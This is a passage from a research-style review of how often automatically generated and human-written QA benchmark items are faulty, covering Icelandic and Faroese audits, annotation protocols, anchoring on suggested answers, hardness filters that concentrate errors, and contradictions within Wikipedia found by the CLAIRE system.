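The auditors rated less than half of the 250 sampled MultiWikiQA items OK. Even if exactly half had been valid, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 56%, so at least two in five of the Icelandic questions very probably have some flaw. The auditors found IcelandicQA "much better", though some of its items also had wrong content.

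Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for MultiWikiQA (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.77) and 0.54 for IcelandicQA (0.39 to 0.68). Most items in the corrected IcelandicQA set were probably "OK", and such an uneven split lowers alpha, so the auditors may have judged IcelandicQA just as carefully.

The volunteers who rated MultiWikiQA for fluency had found far fewer problems. Their Icelandic ratings averaged 2.68 stars out of 3 over 150 ratings, so at least 68% must have been full marks. But the volunteers did not judge the answers, so the question about Sigurjón Nordal's parents could pass as fluent. Its reference answer also passed Smart's automatic check because the words appear in the article.

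The comparison has several weaknesses. The auditors knew which benchmarks were machine-made and acknowledge that this may have biased them. The two sets also differ in generator, prompt and subject. Only MultiWikiQA required answers to be copied letter for letter, which can cause grammatical errors in Icelandic. Arnardóttir and colleagues also published their unreviewed drafts, and auditing those alongside the reviewed questions would be a cleaner test because the generator and prompt would be the same.

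### What the reviewer of IcelandicQA changed

GPT-4 Turbo read and scored 41,569 Wikipedia articles. It also scored each question it wrote from them for quality and relevance to Iceland. A program kept the 29% of drafts for which both scores were at least 0.7. Another program then corrected spelling and grammar, changing 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers.

The reviewer still dropped 216 of the 2,116 Wikipedia drafts they read (10%). Most of the other 1,900 needed a correction, from a spelling fix to a substantial rewrite. If "most" means more than half, the reviewer dropped or corrected over 55% of the drafts.

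That is similar to the share of MultiWikiQA questions that the auditors found flawed, so IcelandicQA probably did better in the audit more because of its reviewer than its generator. The comparison is only rough, because the reviewer also dropped or changed questions that had too little to do with Iceland.

### Separating bad language from bad answers

The Icelandic audit doesn't show how many of the flawed items had a wrong answer and how many just had bad grammar. A study of Faroese, a closely related language, comes closer to separating the two. For *FoQA*, Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions from Faroese Wikipedia, with much the same instructions that Smart later gave Gemini. A native speaker judged 4,130 of the drafts.

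| Verdict | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,759 | 42.6% |
| Bad question, rejected | 1,908 | 46.2% |
| Bad question, repaired | 241 | 5.8% |
| Bad answer | 222 | 5.4% |

Although 57% of the drafts failed, most of the errors were grammatical. GPT-4 Turbo used the wrong gender, left out the word for "in" before a year, or slipped into Icelandic. Such mistakes usually leave the meaning clear, so a model can still answer correctly and get credit. But a small mistake can also change what a question is about. One question was meant to ask what the merlin, a bird, does, but it capitalized "Smyril", which made it the name of a ferry.

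The 5.4% for bad answers is too low, because the annotator rejected any draft whose question had a grammatical error, regardless of the answer. Of the 1,981 drafts whose question passed, 222 (11%) had a bad answer, though some of those answers were only ungrammatical. So for a small language and a generator from 2024, roughly one answer in ten may have been wrong, far fewer than the headline rate suggests.

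Other researchers have already relied on the Icelandic questions. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses MultiWikiQA to measure how often five models give answers that the article doesn't support, and reports higher rates in Icelandic than in English, Danish or German. The models may well be worse at Icelandic, but faulty questions could also account for part of the difference, because models are more likely to give an unsupported answer when the article doesn't contain the right one.

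### Published rates side by side

The table below compares these results with those of earlier projects and a new one, DRBencher. DRBencher generates questions that require both browsing and calculation (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026, *DRBENCHER*). A typical question describes a city without naming it and asks for a calculation based on its population and area. The values come from Wikidata, and a program checks the clues against Wikipedia.

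| Project | Generator | Questions | What counted as a fault | Judges | Sample | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveCLKTBench* | GPT-4o-mini | Multiple choice on films, music and sport | Unsupported answer, or unrelated or overly general question | 3 annotators | Items for a fifth of its entities | 5% |
| AutoBencher | GPT-4 Turbo | Wikipedia topics and mathematics | Wrong answer | Crowd workers and doctoral students | Not stated | 5% |
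| IRB | Multi-step program | A hidden name in a Wikipedia fact | Unclear question, or wrong or non-unique answer | 2 annotators | 200 | 5.5% |
| HopWeaver | QwQ-32B | Facts from two Wikipedia articles | Faulty reasoning | The researchers | 100 | 8% |
| YourBench | Several models | News, government and company pages | Unclear, senseless or unanswerable question | 20 annotators | 2,000 | 15% |
| DRBencher | gpt-oss-120b | Calculations with Wikidata values | Invalid question or answer | 7 annotators | 354 | 24% |
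| FRAMES trial | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Facts from several Wikipedia articles | Invented content | The researchers | Not stated | Over 30% |
| MultiWikiQA, Icelandic | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Answers copied from Wikipedia | Any error of content or language | 3 linguists | 250 | Over 50% |
| IcelandicQA drafts | GPT-4 Turbo | Short answers from Wikipedia | Anything the reviewer dropped or corrected | 1 annotator | 2,116 | Over 55% |
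| FoQA | GPT-4 Turbo | Answers copied from Wikipedia | Any error of content or language | 1 annotator, with a second for part of the review | 4,130 | 57% |

The three highest rates come from Icelandic or Faroese, and in all three the judges counted language errors. For simple questions in English, the best single figure is IRB's 5.5%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Stricter criteria can greatly raise the fault rate for the same questions. *OKBench* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that a program generates from the day's news. Four annotators approved 92% of them for clarity alone, but 66% when the question also had to be about something new. A question about old news may be useless for that benchmark but still have a clear and correct answer.

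Even the 8% failure rate on clarity is uncertain. Two annotators judged the same 40 questions, and they never both called the same one ambiguous.

The error rate also depends on whether it counts whole answers or the entries within them. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) reports that about 91% of the entries in its answers were correct, in two samples of 90 questions each. But an answer can have several entries, and one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong. If every answer had three entries and errors were independent, about a quarter of the answers would contain a mistake.

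Harder questions tend to have more faults, which probably explains part of the gap between HopWeaver and the FRAMES trial. The fault rate also depends on which model writes the questions. In YourBench, questions from o3-mini and Qwen2.5 32B had different approval rates.

A generator's faults also depend on what people ask it to do and what they do with the output. Iceland's two public leaderboards use different translations of the same American school science questions, both made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Icelandic auditors found severe flaws in 7% of the questions in one version and 37% in the other. One item in the worse version is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Translating is a different task from writing questions, but the gap shows that knowing which model was used can tell you little about the quality of the result.

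Most of the generators in the table came out in 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much stronger. They probably make fewer grammatical mistakes in small languages and invent fewer facts. A better generator would help DRBencher less, because many of its wrong answers come from outdated values in the database.

### Discard rates are not fault rates

For IcelandicQA, automatic scores removed 71% of the draft questions from Wikipedia, and a reviewer then dropped 10% of the rest. The same reviewer dropped 64% of the draft questions from news. Arnardóttir and colleagues attribute the high rate for news to subject matter, since many stories had little to do with Icelandic culture or history.

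None of these percentages measures how many drafts had errors. The 90% of Wikipedia drafts that survived the review include every draft the reviewer had to correct, so that figure mostly shows that the drafts were worth repairing. Arnardóttir and colleagues, however, take it as evidence that automatic generation worked well.

Similar figures from other projects are also easy to misread. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which presents a Korean factual test, reports that experts removed 226 of 1,164 questions (19%) that had already passed a check across crowdsourcing platforms, so the 19% is a rejection rate for partly checked questions. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, report that annotators adjusted 8% of the labels in a benchmark that draws partly on Wikipedia. Those labels mark the pages that contain the evidence,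 so the 8% doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

### Which faults are most common

Badly worded questions outnumber wrong answers in most of the projects that report both. The ratio was about ten to one in FoQA, partly because of the order in which the annotator judged each draft. IRB's annotators found a similar imbalance. Vague wording was also the most common complaint about the ListQA drafts, which people wrote.

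Wrong answers do more harm per item, however, because a model can often guess what a clumsy question means.

DRBencher has an unusual mix of faults because a program calculates its answers. Lee and colleagues trace 35% of the errors to outdated Wikidata entries, which affect about 8% of all the questions. If Wikidata has an old population figure for a city, the answer can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

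Fu and colleagues define ten types of fault, including factual errors, vague questions and answers that don't fit the question, but they have no separate category for an outdated answer or a second correct answer. These faults are the hardest to see, and a check based on the source passage alone will tend to miss both.

Format checks catch even less. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of two benchmarks for Indian languages and warns that a benchmark can be structurally complete but still contain questions that nobody can answer.

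### How a hardness filter concentrates faults

As the FACTS Parametric example showed, a hardness filter can turn a low draft error rate into a high one. The increase depends on the share of sound questions that the filter's models answer correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions (5%) have a wrong reference answer, and the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The filter deletes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. Of the 240 questions left, 21% are faulty.

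In general, if a share $e$ of the drafts have wrong answers and the models answer a share $a$ of the sound questions, the faulty share after the filter is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem grows as models improve:

| Sound questions that the models answer | Faulty after the filter, if 1% of drafts are wrong | Faulty after the filter, if 5% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
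| 80% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% |
| 95% | 17% | 51% |

The formula assumes that no model ever agrees with a wrong reference answer. If a model repeated the generator's mistake on 20 of the 50 faulty items, the filter would delete those 20, and 14% of the remaining items would be faulty instead of 21%. Shared mistakes are most likely when the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and answers the questions.

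DRBencher's 24% error rate applies to the questions left after Lee and colleagues discarded any that gpt-oss-120b could reliably answer, either from memory or with a browser and other tools. This kind of filter is especially likely to keep questions with outdated reference answers, because a model that looks up a city's current population, for example, won't match the old answer and so appears to fail. If the filter removed 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones, an error rate of only 6% before filtering would produce the 24%.

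In the example of 1,000 drafts, checking items after the filter is about a quarter of the work of checking them before. Suppose annotators catch 80% of the faulty items and never reject a sound one. Whether they check all 1,000 drafts before filtering or only the 240 that survive the filter, the benchmark ends up with 190 sound items and 10 faulty ones, so 5% of its items are faulty.

When a project checks only a sample, the order affects the published result as well as the cost. In this example, a sample of the drafts would suggest that about 5% of the items are faulty, when 21% of those in the finished benchmark are.

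### How often human-written questions are wrong

The finished human-written benchmarks have lower error rates than anything in the table. Audits put the rate at 1.7% for ListQA and at least 2.8% for SimpleQA. But a second person had checked or independently answered every question in them, while most of the rates in the table are for questions that only programs had checked.

Human drafts are a fairer comparison, and they fare much worse. Up to 13% of the ListQA drafts had a wrong or incomplete answer, more than the total fault rate for IRB or HopWeaver. People aren't necessarily less accurate, though, because a list of three to ten facts gives a writer more chances to make a mistake than a single fact does. When Gill and colleagues had researchers judge human and machine questions side by side, the two did about equally well.

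Human correction can also bring machine drafts close to the standard of human-written questions. For *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted multiple-choice questions from texts about disasters, and experts corrected them. Experts then answered 1,000 of the questions, and 954 of their answers matched the reference. The similar test of SimpleQA produced 944 matches. Matches are easier to get with multiple choice, so DisastQA's slightly better result doesn't mean its questions are sounder.

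A hardness filter has the same effect on human-written questions. SimpleQA's fault rate rose from the original 2.8% to the 12% that Haas and colleagues dropped. The formula gives almost exactly this increase if the models could answer 79% of the sound questions. The match is partly luck, since Haas and colleagues used different criteria from the original team, but it shows that a filter could explain the whole difference.

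The Icelandic audit covers several benchmarks that people wrote or translated, and it found errors in some of them. The auditors found no severe flaws in 109 items from a human translation of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. But a set of human-written questions based on Wikipedia pairs an article about Kim Jong Un with a question about the capital of Bolivia. In Belebele, a reading test, the correct answer to one item should be the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version uses the word for the bird. Belebele's makers reported that the translators did not use machine translation. The auditors doubt this because no fluent speaker would make that mistake.

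## What human checkers catch and what they miss

IcelandicQA's quality probably comes more from its reviewer than from its generator, but reviewers also let faulty items through. The final audit of ListQA found errors even though a second person had checked every question. How many faults remain depends on who checks, what they see and how the project combines their verdicts.

### Choices in a checking protocol

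Crowd workers are cheap and easy to find, but few of them know the subject of a given question. Specialists cost more, and a benchmark that covers all of Wikipedia would need them in many fields. Projects often compromise by using students or trained annotators who can search the web.

Annotators should judge whether a question is clear before they read the evidence passage, because the passage can hide gaps in the question. They should then read the passage and judge whether it supports the answer.

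Correctness and uniqueness need separate ratings, as in FACTS Search, so that annotators also search for other answers that fit.

Human checkers can catch many problems that automatic filters miss. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) made template questions from Wikidata lists, such as everyone who has held a certain political office. Their automatic filters kept only subjects that seemed well documented. Annotators who knew the field then checked whether each list was true and complete. They removed 19% of the remaining subjects overall and 45% of the political offices.

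When annotators disagree, a project can take a vote, ask a third person or drop the item. Wang and colleagues had two annotators work separately and then show each other their evidence, with a senior colleague available to break ties. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94.

They then spot-checked 50 items in each subject area. Whenever they found an error, they reviewed all similar entries and did another round of spot checks, until they found no errors in a round. That took two rounds. Even with no errors in 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for a subject area's error rate extends to 7%.

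### Answering first and comparing afterwards

Checkers who answer a question before seeing the reference answer test it more strictly than those who only confirm that answer, but they take longer and sometimes flag sound questions. In the final test of SimpleQA, only half of the 56 mismatches with the reference answers came from faulty questions.

Answering first can also expose a second correct answer, if enough people would think of it. Suppose a question has two right answers and people are equally likely to think of either. The chance that three annotators all give the listed one is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If only one person in ten would think of the other answer, the chance is $0.9^3$, or 73%. So a project still needs to ask annotators to search for other answers.

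The check in *OKBench* combines both methods. Four doctoral students in computer science each worked through 25 multiple-choice questions about five news articles, using a form with three steps:

1. Guess the answer without the article or any other source.
2. Read the article and answer again.
3. See the reference answer and judge whether the article supports it exactly.

The annotators could not go back and change earlier answers.

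| Result | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Matches after reading | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Reference answers judged supported | 25 | 25 | 13 | 25 | 88 |

Without the guesses, a match after reading might reflect what the annotator already knew instead of the article. In 90 of the 100 cases, the annotator got the answer right only after reading.

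Annotator 3 chose the reference answer every time, then judged 12 of those same answers unsupported. The questions contained dates such as "as of March 21, 2025", and the annotator later said they had been unsure of the article's date and had overthought the task. The researchers blame the design of the form and report that all the answers were correct. That is plausible, since the annotator had just picked those answers from the article. The mismatch also suggests that how strictly people read the instructions affects their verdicts more than their own answers.

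The perfect match between the annotators' answers and the reference answers is good evidence that the reference answers follow from the articles, but the test was fairly easy. The reference answer was always one of the four options, and the annotators could not give a correct answer that the options left out. Open-ended questions, which are more common in Wikipedia benchmarks, would be a harder test of the items.

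Clarity was harder to judge consistently. In a separate panel for *OKBench*, one annotator called 1 of 60 questions ambiguous and another called 10 of 60. They mostly read different questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest they also had different standards.

### Separate checks for clarity and correctness

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer, adapted from existing datasets. Separate groups of people judged clarity and correctness.

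To check clarity, five annotators rated how far they agreed that a question and its options were "clearly written". The question was kept only if more than 80% of them agreed. Taken literally, this means all five had to agree, because four out of five is exactly 80%.

A strict threshold cannot make up for careless ratings, however. Each rating cost only about 1.2 cents, and the legal documents in the source collection average 727 words. An annotator who read one document for each rating, at 240 words a minute, would earn about 24 cents an hour. The annotators probably glanced at each question and judged whether its wording looked clear, which would not reveal that a question was ambiguous given its passage.

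The check on correctness was far more careful. Three experienced annotators, paid at least $35 an hour, checked 1,650 questions, with at least two of them judging each one. They were instructed to spend at least five minutes on each question. If two annotators disagreed, a third reviewed both decisions and either chose the final answer or dropped the question.

Xu and colleagues report dropping 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 for poor quality. Those total 93, but the finished benchmark has 1,604 questions, only 46 fewer than the initial 1,650. Either way, the check removed no more than 6% of the questions.

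The annotators also saw the original answer and the answers of four unnamed models. The instructions told them to solve the question before looking at these answers, but nothing enforced this. The form in *OKBench* is safer because it withholds the reference answer until the annotator has committed to their own.

### How many annotators should approve an item

We can calculate what each extra annotator adds. Let $e$ be the draft error rate, $s$ the share of faulty items that one annotator catches, and $f$ the share of sound items that one annotator wrongly rejects. Suppose $k$ annotators judge every item independently and all of them must approve it.

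One annotator misses a faulty item with probability $1-s$, so all $k$ miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$. Faulty items that pass therefore make up $e(1-s)^k$ of all drafts. By the same reasoning, sound items that pass make up $(1-e)(1-f)^k$. The residual error rate is the faulty share of everything that passes:

$$\frac{e(1-s)^k}{e(1-s)^k+(1-e)(1-f)^k}$$

Suppose 30% of drafts are faulty, and each annotator catches 80% of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Then 8.7% of the accepted drafts are faulty with one annotator, 2.1% with two and 0.5% with three.

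The table compares these results with a rule under which a third annotator decides only when the first two disagree. The comparison assumes that the third annotator decides without seeing the others' verdicts, and that checking stops as soon as the outcome is certain.

| Rule | Residual error rate | Sound drafts lost | Judgments per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 8.7% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Two, and both must approve | 2.1% | 19% | 1.7 |
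| Three, and all must approve | 0.5% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Two, with a third to settle disagreements | 4.4% | 3% | 2.2 |

Requiring three approvals takes about as much checking as using a third annotator to settle disagreements, and it lets through far fewer faults, but it discards more than a quarter of the sound drafts. That loss matters little for machine drafts like those in FACTS Search, which are easy to replace. It wastes too much work when a person spent an hour on each question, so human-written benchmarks have more reason to use a third annotator to settle disagreements.

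### When one fault deceives everyone

The formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Almost any annotator would notice that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, but hardly any would object to Levi's Stadium as the venue for "Denver's third Super Bowl" unless they knew about the team's earlier games.

Suppose a quarter of the faulty items deceive everyone and each annotator catches 80% of the rest. With three annotators, the residual error rate is

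$$\frac{0.3\,(0.25+0.75\times0.2^3)}{0.3\,(0.25+0.75\times0.2^3)+0.7\times0.9^3}\approx 13\%$$

This is about 28 times the rate under independence. Adding a third annotator doesn't help: the rate is 12.9% with two and 13.1% with three, because the third finds almost no new faults but still rejects sound items. Once two people have checked an item in the same way, a project gains more if the next person checks it differently, for example by answering the question without seeing the reference answer.

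High agreement between annotators does not rule out this problem, since people who all miss the same fault agree perfectly.

### The pull of a suggested answer

People who see a proposed answer tend to accept it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

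Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the form displayed them. The overlap was still at least 81% in the version of the form that labeled the suggestions as coming from AI.

The suggestions also made the workers agree more with each other. All five chose the same GPT-4 theme 8% of the time without help, and 38% of the time when the form highlighted the suggested themes in advance. Anyone relying on agreement statistics would conclude that the annotators had become more reliable.

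Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1, using the majority's labels as the reference answers. It averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A benchmark whose annotators confirm a model's answers may favour that model in the same way.

Showing workers suggestions did not save time. They took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

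The effect is probably weaker for questions with a definite answer, because an annotator can look up a birth year but not the correct theme of a conversation. It is likely strongest for items like "kevin abstract hometown", where the proposed answer is defensible and the annotator has to decide whether another is equally good.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text in several languages, describes a safeguard in which annotators see the model's label only after they have recorded their own. The project can still use the model to find human mistakes. For example, annotators looking for signs that a writer was vegetarian overlooked "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), but the model caught it.

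### Shared sources and missing expertise

Annotators can also make the same mistake because they read the same web page. Three people who type a question into Google will see much the same results, and several of those pages may have copied their facts from Wikipedia, including any errors, so all three approvals may rest on one source.

Xu and colleagues encouraged annotators to use Google but banned AI assistants. Google now often puts a summary written by a Gemini model above its results, so an annotator who follows both rules may still read a model's answer first. This matters most when Gemini also wrote the draft, because the summary may repeat the draft's mistake. Annotators can reduce the risk by opening a source and recording the sentence that supports the answer.

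A lack of expertise has a similar effect, because people who don't know a subject tend to accept the same plausible errors. Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answer their questions. They added fake options to catch inattentive workers and threw out submissions that took less than a minute. The remaining workers chose exactly the right set of options for only 17.9% of the questions, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, did so for 41.8%. Finding every correct option among as many as 15 is a harsh test, but workers who find it this hard are unlikely to notice when a reference answer omits a correct option.

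Experts miss errors too. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports about their own fields. The researchers planted claims they already knew to be sound or false, and four in five of these contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Even if they got every sound claim wrong, they must also have misjudged about a quarter of the false ones.

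In later rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from extra time with the claims, but the result suggests that people judge better when they can weigh evidence on both sides than when they have to find it all themselves.

Checking one of these claims can take hours, so annotators probably do better on simple Wikipedia questions. Planting known faults among the drafts is still useful there, because a project rarely knows what share of faults its annotators catch, and this measures it directly. The planted faults should include second correct answers and outdated facts as well as obvious mistakes, or the annotators will seem more thorough than they are.

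### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator may also paste the question into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If the chatbot makes the same mistake as the generator, the human check won't catch it.

Most evidence on this habit comes from surveys and other writing tasks. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw clear signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used a model after researchers asked them not to.

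The latest measurement suggests that AI-assisted submissions are less common than earlier measurements indicated. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) links ChatGPT histories to Prolific records instead of relying on what people admit.

The study covers 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. According to its title, few submissions involved AI, and a small number of people made most of those that did. The researchers who commissioned the work routinely approved these submissions.

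These results conflict less than they seem to, because a third of participants can use a chatbot occasionally while only a small share of submissions involve one. But the true share may be higher than the latest study suggests. People who break the rules may be less willing to hand over their ChatGPT histories, as the study's participants had agreed to do, and those histories do not show the use of other chatbots.

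Even rare chatbot use can damage a benchmark if it is concentrated among a few annotators. Suppose one of three annotators always copies a chatbot that approves the generator's answers. The researchers think they have three independent checks but have only two, which raises the residual error rate in the earlier example from 0.5% to 2.1%.

Such an annotator would be hard to spot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. An annotator who only ticks "correct" or "incorrect" leaves no writing style to examine, so a better test is to plant wrong answers that popular chatbots are known to give and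 see who approves them.

### Sending only doubtful items to people

Some projects have models check every item and ask people only about the doubtful ones. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from research articles on tropical diseases. Three models from different companies judged every answer option three times, giving nine votes per option. The program rejected options with fewer than five votes in favour and accepted those with six or more. A person decided only when an option got exactly five.

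Under this rule, people reviewed only 1.5% to 3.9% of the options across the three parts of the benchmark. But the rule lets some serious disagreements pass without review. If one model rejects an option all three times and the other two always accept it, the option gets six votes and passes. Repeated votes from the same model also add little independent evidence, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

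Three doctoral students later rated 120 finished questions from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average for answer correctness was at least 2.81 in every part of the benchmark. That is a good result, but with an average of 2.81, up to 9.5% of the ratings could still be "poor". Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families can share blind spots, and the faults they all miss would never reach the human reviewer.

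A medical study shows that disagreement is a useful but limited warning. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model checked claims about heart treatment against official guidelines. An expert then reviewed 100 claims that the model had accepted, without knowing the verdicts, and found five errors. All were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

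Of the claims that a second model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. These percentages are consistent with 3 errors in 11 claims and 2 in 89, so the exact ratio between the two error rates is uncertain, but disputed claims are a good place to start a human review.

Checking only the claims that the second model disputed is not enough, because there are so few of them. The study estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The error rates for disputed and undisputed claims average out to that figure only if about 4% of the accepted claims were disputed. Reviewing all the disputed claims would uncover roughly a third of the errors. The rest would be among the undisputed claims, and people would find them only by checking a random sample as well.

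## Whether support in Wikipedia makes an answer correct

An annotator can read the evidence passage carefully and still approve a wrong answer, because the passage may be wrong. For example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. An editor may have copied the wrong date.

Suppose a generator sees only the table and asks, "In what year did Châtellerault become a duchy?" An annotator who checks the reference answer, 1492, against the table will approve it. An annotator who happens to read the duke's biography instead will reject it. Their verdicts differ because an approval can mean three different things:

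| Claim | What an annotator has to read | Is it true of the answer 1492? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence passage supports the answer. | The passage | Yes |
| The rest of Wikipedia agrees. | Other articles on the subject | No |
| The answer is true. | Reliable sources outside Wikipedia | No |

Many projects, including MultiWikiQA and AutoBencher, check only the first claim. The annotators for FACTS Parametric tested the third by searching the wider web.

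### How CLAIRE searches for contradictions

The Châtellerault example comes from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. One conflicting passage shows that a fact is contradicted, but ruling out any contradiction would require reading the whole encyclopedia, which nobody can do. In early trials, people were good at judging whether two passages conflicted but slow to find the second passage. The team therefore built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches for passages that may conflict with a fact and a person decides whether they do.

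CLAIRE starts from a single short fact that makes sense on its own. The model can take up to ten steps, and at each one it can search other Wikipedia articles, request an explanation of an unfamiliar term, or request a summary that distinguishes between similar names. It then scores the fact from 0 (no contradiction) to 1 (certain contradiction) and shows its evidence.

The summaries of similar names prevent many false alarms. For example, one article gives 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, and another gives 1805. These are two members of the same gunmaking family, so both dates can be right.

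Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with tools of their own choice, such as search engines and chatbots. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article could be smaller. Some editors also disliked the false alarms. In one case, CLAIRE flagged a building's Georgian style and Palladian influence as contradictory, although a building can have both.

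### At least 3.3% of facts

Semnani and colleagues estimated how common contradictions are by drawing 700 random facts from the Wikipedia dump of November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. The published 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, while the Wilson method gives 1.9% to 5.5%.

The true rate is probably higher, because people reviewed only the facts that CLAIRE flagged. CLAIRE was also instructed to search outside the fact's own article, so it would miss contradictions within that article. In a later test on human-labelled facts, its published scores imply that it caught about 86% of the contradicted ones. At that rate, the 23 confirmed cases would imply a true rate of 3.8%. Even this may be too low, because the people who labelled those facts relied on CLAIRE's evidence and could have missed the same contradictions.

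A contradicted fact may still be true. If every contradiction is between a right statement and a wrong one, and generators use both equally often, about 1.6% of reference answers would be wrong for this reason alone. That is about as large as the entire residual error rate in the ListQA audit, and the audit would have missed these errors. A hardness filter would increase the share of wrong answers. If the filter's models can answer 80% of the sound questions, the share would rise from 1.6% to 7.5% by the formula given earlier.

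Semnani and colleagues found similar problems in two existing datasets. In AmbigQA, whose questions are meant to have one answer each, other Wikipedia text contradicted 4.0% of the answers (plus or minus 1.1 points). FEVEROUS is a set of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports or refutes them. Of the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) conflicted with other Wikipedia text. The rate may be higher just because the claims are longer. The claim about the Duke of Châtellerault, for example, contains two dates. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, a claim with two facts has a 6.5% chance.

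### Mostly numbers, often off by one

Semnani and colleagues also used CLAIRE to build WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. GPT-4o first split 10,000 passages from important articles into 89,300 facts, and a filter kept 1,880 that another passage might contradict. Annotators then compared these facts with their source passages, leaving the final 955.

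The 925 discarded facts are about 1% of everything GPT-4o extracted, but nearly half of what the filter kept. A search for contradictions evidently finds the model's misreadings as well as Wikipedia's mistakes, so a project that uses one to find bad reference answers should first check that each extracted fact matches its source passage.

Of the 955 facts, 331 (34.7%) were inconsistent. This share can't be generalized to Wikipedia as a whole, because the filter had selected suspicious facts. Numerical contradictions made up 54.7% of the inconsistencies, and 42% of the numerical ones were off by one. For instance, the article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable sentence to the 28th century BC, while a list of languages dates the same sentence to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. Noticing this contradiction requires a third article, which identifies the object that carries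 the sentence.

This is awkward for question writers, because years and quantities are convenient reference answers. They are short and easy to grade, but a difference of one makes a reply wrong.

Some differences between Wikipedia articles are harmless in an encyclopedia but can cause grading errors in a benchmark. One article equates the New York subway's five-cent fare of 1904 with $2 in 2023 money, and another with $1.70. Semnani and colleagues did not count this as a contradiction, since the first figure may be rounded. But if $2 were the reference answer, a grader could easily mark $1.70 wrong. Accepting a range of answers, as SimpleQA Verified does, would prevent this.

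Semnani and colleagues report inconsistency rates of 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics, but these figures are not safe to use. If they were rates, even mathematics, which the paper singles out as reliable, would be well above the overall 3.3%. The appendix describes the same figures as a distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims", so they may be each subject's share of the unconfirmed flags. That reading doesn't quite fit either, because 5.6% of 44 flags is about 2.5 facts, and the count should be a whole number. In any case, 23 confirmed contradictions are too few to rank subjects.

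### Contradictions that editors have already marked

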